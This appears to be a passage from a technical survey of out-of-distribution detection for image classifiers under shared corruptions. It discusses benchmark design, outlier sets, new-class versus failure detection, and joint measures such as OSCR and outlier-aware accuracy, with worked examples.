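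These results seem to conflict with *ImageNet-OOD*, which found detectors more sensitive to appearance than to new classes. But the ImageNet collection contains a limited range of styles. When Long and colleagues generated outliers in 51 styles, including papercut and stained glass, the Mahalanobis detector gained 2.91 points per covariate level and 2.71 per semantic level. In this set, extreme styles made outliers easier for several detectors to find. But the known-class images were ordinary photographs, so detectors may also have reacted to traces of the image generator.

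The grading has two weaknesses. The rotation doesn't fully separate content from style. CLIP still identified the right ImageNet class 7.3% of the time using only the style half, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The two distances are also correlated. Among real images at the highest covariate level, 38,703 were at the highest semantic level and none at the lowest. A detector that reacts only to appearance could therefore seem to improve as the classes become less familiar.

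Long and colleagues didn't corrupt the known-class images and outliers together. A researcher could use their grid to choose outliers with similar covariate distances but different semantic distances, and apply the same corruptions to all of them. It would then be easier to tell whether a detector's advantage on far outliers comes from the outliers' classes or their appearance.

### Why rankings change

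The ranking of detectors often changes between outlier sets on clean images too. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared softmax, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and a distance-based method of their own on 16 pairs of known and outlier datasets. No method was best on all 16. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only three when they trained the networks on a tenth of the data. They attribute this drop to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few images.

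They also built two small artificial datasets to show that such reversals don't depend on tuning or implementation. A one-dimensional example illustrates the idea. Suppose two known classes lie around −2 and +2, with the classifier's boundary at 0. Outliers at 8 are far from all the training data, so a distance-based detector finds them easily. But they are also far from the boundary, so softmax confidence is higher for them than for the known classes. Outliers at 0 produce low softmax confidence, but a distance-based detector can miss them if a few training points lie close by. In the two-dimensional versions, softmax scored 0 on the first dataset and 1 on the second, while the distance-based method scored 1 and 0.325.

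Later benchmarks with many more detectors support the finding. Zhang and colleagues evaluated nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found that none was best on every dataset. *RankOOD* (2025) reports a reversal like the one in the matched test. With ImageNet classes, softmax scored higher than ODIN on its near outliers (an average of 0.833 versus 0.803), but ODIN scored higher on its far outliers (0.917 versus 0.901).

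CLIP-based detectors show similar reversals. NegLabel compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a long list of unrelated words. In tests by Adaloglou and colleagues, it had the second-highest AUROC of ten methods on iNaturalist, at 0.994, and the lowest on ImageNet-OOD, at 0.827. Increasing the number of unrelated words from 10,000 to 40,000 raised its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD to 0.884 but lowered it on iNaturalist to 0.986. The choice between the two lengths therefore depends on whether the list is tuned on plants (iNaturalist) or new objects (ImageNet-OOD).

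### Choosing outlier sets for a matched test

Since no outlier set avoids all these problems, a matched test needs several sets with different weaknesses. For ImageNet-C, the following would be a defensible choice, with the same corruptions applied to each:

| Outlier set | Reason to include it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | New objects, collected in the same way as the known-class images | No living things |
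| NINCO | Hand-checked images, including many animals and plants | Images come from several other sources |
| OpenImage-O | Varied subjects and few known-class objects | Different collection process from ImageNet |
| Textures, after cleaning | Clearly different content | Removing only the four most obviously overlapping categories still leaves about 20% known-class images |

ImageNet-O is still useful as a deliberately hard test, but researchers should report its results separately and state how its images were chosen, especially when they test a ResNet-50. Places needs thorough cleaning before researchers can learn much about unknown classes from its results.

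CIFAR-100-C is the obvious near set for CIFAR-10-C, and CIFAR-10-C works as the near set for CIFAR-100-C. Tiny-ImageNet can serve as a second near set once the researcher has removed the shared classes. SVHN and Textures provide far outliers. For scenes, a researcher can use the Places365 set that Zhang and colleagues use with CIFAR, from which they removed 1,305 overlapping images.

Outliers used for tuning should come from classes that are not in the test, as Zhang and colleagues require. The tuning images can also carry different corruptions from the test images. Li and Shelhamer tuned their thresholds on four corruption types outside the usual 15, including speckle noise and spatter, and got the same thresholds as when they tuned on the test corruptions.

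When a detector or model adapts, researchers should test it on each outlier set alone and then on a mixture of all the sets. A fixed detector's AUROC on the mixture can be calculated from its separate results, so it provides a baseline without another run. If an adapting detector beats the fixed detector on each set alone but does worse than it on the mixture, the adapting detector's advantage depends on the outliers having a common source.

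## Whether the matched test fits real use

The main argument for corrupting both sets in a test is that the same conditions can affect both in real use. A street camera in fog, for example, films dogs and house numbers through the same fog. This was one of Gao and colleagues' reasons for corrupting both sets. If fog is equally common in photographs of known classes and photographs of outliers, it provides no evidence about which of the two a photograph shows. If one photograph in 100 shows an outlier and 30% of each group is foggy, then one in 100 of the foggy photographs shows an outlier, the same share as in clear weather.

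Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, give similar examples. A self-driving car crossing a continent should keep driving when it passes houses in unfamiliar styles, but hand control to the driver at a new type of junction. In medicine, a detector should respond to an unusual cell structure and ignore artefacts from the equipment.

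Known-class images and outliers can come from the same camera but differ in how often they show conditions such as fog. If the outliers are deer that cross the street mostly at dawn, when mist is common, fog might appear in 60% of the outlier photographs and 30% of the others. If 1% of all photographs show an outlier, about 2% of the foggy ones would. A matched test would still measure how well a detector separates the two groups within fog, but choosing one threshold for all weather would require knowing how often fog actually appears in each group.

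Fog also hides distant objects more than close ones. In a simple physical model, an object at distance $d$ keeps a fraction $e^{-\beta d}$ of its clear-weather contrast, where $\beta$ describes the density of the fog. With $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, a car 20 metres away keeps 67% of its contrast, while an unfamiliar object 60 metres away keeps 30%. The standard fog corruption works on flat photographs and does not depend on distance, so a matched test gives both objects the same severity. Unequal severity can greatly affect detection, as it did when DART ranked almost every pair of images the wrong way round.

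### Choosing a design for the source of the images

The argument for matching fails if outliers reach the system by a different route from known-class images. A plant-identification service might receive dim, blurred phone photographs of plants, along with sharp screenshots that show no plant. In that case only the known-class images vary in quality, so a full-spectrum test is closer to real use than a matched one.

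Outliers can also have worse image quality than known-class images. A museum might build a classifier for studio photographs of its own coins and then receive visitors' phone pictures of other objects. Poor image quality would help identify these outliers, but it would stop being a reliable clue once a visitor sent a phone picture of a coin from a known class.

In other systems, the degradation itself is the fault to detect. A factory may want an alarm when a camera lens gets dirty, and a label printer's inspection camera should reject a blurred label even if the design is familiar. None of the four test designs measures this under the label rule, which still counts a blurred familiar label as a known-class image. Measuring it requires comparing clean known-class images with degraded ones, as Tian and colleagues did with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C.

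| Situation | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| One camera in steady, clear conditions | Both sets clean |
| One camera, with weather or noise that affects everything it films | Matched |
| Known objects in mixed quality, unknown ones from a clean source | Full-spectrum |
| Known objects from a controlled source, unknown ones in poor quality | Outliers only |
| Degradation is the fault to detect | Clean against degraded known-class images |

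Some systems need separate detectors for new classes and for changed conditions. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a car whose vision system learned to recognise other cars in daylight. It needs one detector to flag a bicycle, which is a new class, and another to flag nightfall, when the classes are familiar but accuracy is likely to drop.

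A single score could do well on tests of detecting both new objects and changed conditions. If it rose by the same amount for every night-time image, it would detect nightfall and keep the same AUROC in a matched test. But an operator who saw a high score wouldn't know whether the car had encountered a new object or night had fallen.

### New-class detection and failure detection

In a matched test, an image's true class determines whether it is an outlier, so a badly corrupted image of a dog counts as a known-class image even if the classifier labels it "cat". *ImageNet-OOD* calls this *new-class detection*. Failure detection would reject the dog image because the classifier got it wrong. Which approach is better depends on what the system does next.

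New-class detection suits a system that collects unfamiliar objects to learn new classes from them, because another picture of a known class, such as a dog, is no use for that. Failure detection suits a system that acts on the label. If a car's classifier mistakes a pedestrian in fog for a road sign, the error is about as dangerous whether or not "pedestrian" was a training class.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue for failure detection on safety grounds. They object that ordinary tests reward a detector for accepting known-class images that the classifier gets wrong.

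Six foggy photographs are enough to show how the two rules can rank detectors differently. As before, a higher score means more outlier-like.

| Photograph | Classifier's label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | 20 | 10 |
| Truck | Truck | 40 | 20 |
| Cat | Dog | 10 | 40 |
| Ship | Aeroplane | 30 | 60 |
| House number 3 | Cat | 35 | 30 |
| House number 8 | Truck | 50 | 50 |

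For new-class detection, the four animal and vehicle images should score lower than the two house-number images, which gives eight pairs to rank. Detector A ranks seven correctly, for an AUROC of 0.875, and detector B ranks five correctly, for 0.625.

For failure detection, the detector should accept only the dog and the truck. The other four images should score higher than these two, which again makes eight pairs. Detector A now ranks four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, while detector B ranks all eight correctly and has an AUROC of 1. Detector A's advantage in new-class detection came partly from giving low scores to the misclassified cat and ship.

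*ImageNet-OOD* found a smaller reversal of the same kind in real detectors. It compared maximum softmax probability with the largest logit, averaging over 13 networks on clean images. The largest logit was slightly better at new-class detection (0.805 to 0.798), but softmax was better at failure detection (0.869 to 0.841). This happened because the largest logit ranked misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar than softmax did, while both ranked the outliers almost identically.

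Zhu and colleagues report a larger reversal on a ResNet-50, averaged over four outlier sets. When they counted all of ImageNet's validation images as known, softmax's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's. When they counted only the correctly classified ones, it was 16.55% better. A result on clean images can therefore depend heavily on which images count as known, which papers may mention only briefly.

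The choice between new-class detection and failure detection matters more under corruption, because the classifier makes more mistakes. *ImageNet-OOD* compared corrupted ImageNet-C images with clean outliers. Softmax had an average AUROC of 0.555 for new-class detection and 0.808 for failure detection, with the same photographs and scores used for both.

The higher number is not necessarily more encouraging. If a classifier gets 18.2% of known-class images right and the test contains an equal number of outliers, 45% of the images the detector should reject are known-class images that the classifier got wrong. A detector could then reach a respectable AUROC largely by recognising these mistakes, even if it was poor at spotting new classes.

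Under failure detection, the set of images to reject depends on the network, and it can change during the test if the model adapts. The label rule avoids this problem but has borderline cases. A network trained to distinguish dogs from vehicles may have learned to distinguish animals from vehicles. *ImageNet-OOD* points out that a cat could then count as either a new class or an animal with an unfamiliar appearance.

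### The open-set classification rate

The 18.2% accuracy comes from Li and Shelhamer, who tested an unadapted ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. A perfect new-class detector added to this network would have an AUROC of 1. It would accept all the known-class images and reject all the outliers, but the network would still mislabel 818 of every 1,000 accepted images.

Li and Shelhamer therefore also report the *open-set classification rate* (OSCR), a measure from a 2018 paper by Dhamija and colleagues. It counts a known-class image as a success only if the system both accepts it and labels it correctly. For a threshold $\tau$, let

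$$\mathrm{CCR}(\tau) = \frac{|\{x \in K : S(x) < \tau,\ \hat{y}(x) = y(x)\}|}{|K|}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{|\{x \in O : S(x) < \tau\}|}{|O|},$$

where $K$ is the set of known-class images, $O$ is the set of outliers, $\hat{y}(x)$ is the classifier's label and $y(x)$ is the true one. CCR is the share of known-class images that the system accepts and labels correctly, and FPR is the share of outliers it accepts. OSCR is the area under the curve of CCR against FPR across all thresholds.

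Like AUROC, it has a simple interpretation in terms of random pairs. OSCR is the probability that the classifier labels a random known-class image correctly and that a random outlier scores higher than this image. It can therefore never exceed the classifier's accuracy, and it factorises as

$$\mathrm{OSCR} = \text{accuracy} \times \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct}},$$

where $\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}$ compares outliers only with correctly classified known-class images. In the example with six photographs, accuracy is 0.5. Detector A ranks three of the four relevant pairs correctly, so its OSCR is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Detector B ranks all four correctly and reaches the maximum of 0.5.

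The next table gives Li and Shelhamer's results for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-O-C with equal numbers of known-class images and outliers. The last column is OSCR divided by accuracy, which estimates $\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}$ if both published measures were computed from the same outlier score.

| Network and method | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR | OSCR ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no adaptation | 18.2% | 0.435 | 0.120 | 0.66 |
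| ResNet-50, OSTTA | 38.3% | 0.430 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-50, UniEnt | 35.5% | 0.501 | 0.241 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16, SAR | 53.7% | 0.685 | 0.436 | 0.81 |

OSTTA and the unadapted network look equally bad on AUROC, but OSTTA's OSCR is almost twice as high because OSTTA classifies more than twice as many known-class images correctly.

The last column also helps explain the unadapted network's AUROC of 0.435. Outliers scored higher than correctly classified images about 66% of the time. For the overall figure to be 0.435, outliers must have scored higher than misclassified images only about 39% of the time. The below-chance result therefore comes from the known-class images that the network misclassified. The detector could partly separate correctly classified images from outliers.

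Two methods can also have similar OSCRs but differ in accuracy and AUROC. Li and Shelhamer ran a full-spectrum test that paired the paintings, cartoons and other renditions in ImageNet-R with ordinary ImageNet-O photographs. EATA, another adaptation method, had an accuracy of 43.8% and an AUROC of 0.508, while SoTTA had 38.8% and 0.780. Their OSCRs were nearly equal, at 0.312 and 0.318, so someone choosing between them would also need to see accuracy and AUROC.

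### Outlier-aware accuracy

Wang and colleagues propose another joint measure, *outlier-aware accuracy* (OAA). At a given threshold, it is the share of all test images that the system handles correctly:

$$\mathrm{OAA} = \frac{p_{ci} + p_{co}}{|D_{\text{id}}| + |D_{\text{ood}}|}.$$

Here $p_{ci}$ counts the accepted images with correct labels, and $p_{co}$ counts the rejected images that belong to the out-of-distribution set $D_{\text{ood}}$ and have wrong labels. Wang and colleagues put corrupted images of known classes into $D_{\text{ood}}$. A foggy image of a dog therefore counts as a success if the system labels it "dog" and accepts it, or labels it "cat" and rejects it.

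At a threshold of 25, detector B accepts the dog and the truck and rejects the other four photographs, for an OAA of 6/6. Detector A accepts the dog and the misclassified cat. It gets credit for the dog, the rejected ship and the two house numbers, for an OAA of 4/6. Under the label rule, the ship and the misclassified cat both belong in $D_{\text{id}}$ and rejecting them earns no credit, so OAA falls to 4/6 for detector B and 3/6 for detector A. A paper that reports OAA on corrupted images has to state which set those images belong to.

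OAA also depends on the proportion of outliers, unlike AUROC and OSCR for a fixed detector and classifier. With the unadapted ResNet-50 and equal numbers of known-class images and outliers, the highest possible OAA under the label rule is (18.2 + 100)/200 = 59.1%. A system that rejected every image would get 50%, or 90% if outliers made up 90% of the images. OAA is therefore most useful when the test has roughly the same proportion of outliers as real use.

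Wang and colleagues average OAA over many thresholds to avoid choosing one. For classifiers with ordinary training, this average was 0.661 with softmax, 0.658 with the largest logit and 0.655 with energy. Average AUROC on their large benchmark gave the reverse order, with energy at 0.79 and softmax at 0.78. That AUROC counts every corrupted image as one to detect, while OAA counts accepting a corrupted image as correct if the classifier still labels it correctly. Both gaps are small, and the average over thresholds includes many that nobody would use.

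### Should a detector flag covariate shift?

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) would want the detector to flag the foggy dog. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they argue that detectors should find covariate shift as well as new classes because both can make predictions unreliable. An alert warns the user and gives the system a chance to adapt.

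Their method transforms a network's features $Z$ into new features $\tilde{Z}$ that separate in-distribution images from the rest. Part of the loss it minimises is an *information bottleneck*,

$$\mathrm{IB} = I(Z;\tilde{Z}) - \beta\, I(\tilde{Z};Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, $\beta$ is a weight, and $Y$ is 0 for in-distribution images and 1 for the others. Minimising this term removes information from the features unless it helps to predict $Y$.

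The formula works with either definition of an outlier, but the definition determines whether the new features should preserve information about fog. If foggy known-class images have $Y=1$, fog helps to predict $Y$, so the features should preserve that information. In a matched test, fog is equally common at both values of $Y$. Its presence alone doesn't help to predict $Y$, so there is no reason to preserve it.

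Mondal and colleagues report that their method ranked among the top three of 21 on every dataset and network they tested, including datasets with covariate shift. This is evidence that one method can respond to both new classes and covariate shift. But because their approach also counts corrupted images of known classes as things to detect, the results don't show that it can find a new class among them.

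Zhu and colleagues argue against either rejecting or accepting all corrupted images. A network classifies many of them correctly, so rejecting them all would discard correct predictions, while accepting them all would keep the incorrect ones.

Part of this disagreement disappears if the system monitors its conditions separately from its objects. Fog affects every image for hours, so the system can detect it from many images instead of one. Suppose fog raises an average image's score by half a standard deviation. A single foggy image would score higher than a single clear one only 64% of the time, but the average of 100 independent foggy images would lie five standard errors above the average for clear images. The system could use that average to warn about fog and still judge each object by its class.

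In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic criticism, arguing that common detectors do not measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure whether the image's features are unusual, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label. A classifier of cats and dogs could confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane had the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

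One experiment used a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as the outliers. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537. Corruption played no part in this failure, so a low AUROC in a matched test may also be due to overlapping features. Running the test on clean images as well would help to show whether it is.

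Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on labelled features from known-class images and outliers, then tested it on new examples. Even with these labels, it couldn't fully separate the two groups on difficult outlier sets. For the Mahalanobis detector, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the best directions requires knowing which outliers to expect.

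Detectors measure unusual features or label uncertainty, but a matched test requires them to identify whether an image belongs to a known class. Corruption widens this gap, since a foggy dog can have unusual features and an uncertain label and still belong to a known class. This supports using matched tests to expose the weakness, but also suggests that a better formula alone won't remove it. The criticism applies less to detectors that learn from the test stream, because their training includes outliers, but they then depend on which outliers the stream contains.

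Li and colleagues' standard for an outlier is whether the image comes from a different distribution. A foggy photo of a dog could then count as an outlier even if dogs are a known class, so a detector that met this standard might still fail a matched test.

### Shared shifts other than the standard corruptions

The 15 standard corruptions mostly reduce image quality. Photographs can also vary in style, place or equipment without any loss of quality, and these changes can affect both known and unknown classes.

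Smeu and colleagues built tests of this kind, in which both groups appear in a style that was absent from the detector's training images. They used three datasets:

- **DomainNet** contains pictures of common objects. The detector learned from clipart, infographics, paintings and photographs, and the test used sketches and quick drawings.
- **fMoW** contains satellite images of buildings. The training images came from Europe, America, Asia and Africa, and the test images from Australia.
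- **COCOShift** contains objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto landscapes. The test used types of landscape that didn't appear in training.

In each case, some of the test classes were familiar and others were new. Smeu and colleagues calculated AUROC for each test style and averaged the results, as in a matched test with several corruptions. The table gives results for a nearest-neighbour detector using features from three networks. BLIP-2, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text. The COCOShift column uses the version in which the familiar classes appeared almost entirely against certain landscapes during training.

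| Features | DomainNet | fMoW | COCOShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.506 | 0.590 | 0.798 |
| CLIP | 0.608 | 0.543 | 0.945 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.651 | 0.586 | 0.967 |

Detectors using ResNet-18 were barely better than guessing at finding new classes among sketches and drawings. CLIP and BLIP-2 did better on DomainNet and COCOShift but not on the satellite images. One likely reason is that their training data included many artistic styles. Smeu and colleagues require a feature network trained on the relevant styles and objects, so the test style is new to the detector but not necessarily to the network that supplies its features.

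These AUROCs don't show how much the new style worsened detection. The researchers divided the DomainNet classes at random, so some new classes may closely resemble familiar ones and be hard to detect in any style. Testing the same classes in a familiar style would provide a baseline.

Their own method, Stylist, removes the features that depend most on style. For each feature $i$, it measures how much the distribution of values differs between pairs of training styles $a$ and $b$:

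$$\text{score}_i = \mathbb{E}_{a \neq b}\left[W\big(p(f_i \mid a),\, p(f_i \mid b)\big)\right],$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. Stylist then discards the features with the highest scores. With ResNet-18 features, this raised the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC from 0.798 to 0.851 on COCOShift but only from 0.506 to 0.508 on DomainNet.

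The largest gain was on fMoW, where a version of the detector with rescaled features improved from 0.419 to 0.499, which is still no better than chance. The published gains were also measured using the best proportion of features to keep. Choosing that proportion in practice would require labelled examples of new classes in the new style.

Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien (2025), in *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, test their method on both corrupted digits and brain scans. The method learns only from normal examples. One part compresses the images, and another draws a boundary around the compressed normal examples. They train the two parts together so that new normal examples also fall inside the boundary. They use MNIST-C, the corrupted version of MNIST, to test whether the method can still distinguish normal digits from anomalous ones when the type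 of corruption changes. They then look for lesions in brain scans from different scanners and patients of different ages. They report that the method was robust in both experiments.

The brain scans are a natural example of a matched test. Pinon and colleagues assess individual voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, as well as whole images. Healthy tissue and a lesion in the same scan come from the same machine and patient. A different scanner may change the texture of the whole image, but this affects both, and the detector should respond only to the lesion. Age is less clear-cut because an older brain can look different without having a lesion. That difference is a distraction when doctors are looking for lesions but may be the main interest in a study of ageing.

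Industrial inspection allows an even closer match, because an engineer can photograph the same parts twice. Suppose a factory replaces the lamp above a production line. The engineer could photograph sound and scratched parts under both lamps and calculate three AUROCs. Two compare sound parts with scratched ones, once under each lamp, and should be high. The third compares the sound parts under the old lamp with the same parts under the new one, and should be about 0.5. If it is much higher, the detector will probably raise false alarms under the new lamp.

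This works for scratches, but a dimmer lamp and a dull coating can change the pixels in the same way. A detector given only a photograph of the part can't distinguish the two. Placing a patch of known brightness in every photograph would help, because a dimmer lamp darkens both the patch and the part, while a dull coating changes only the part.
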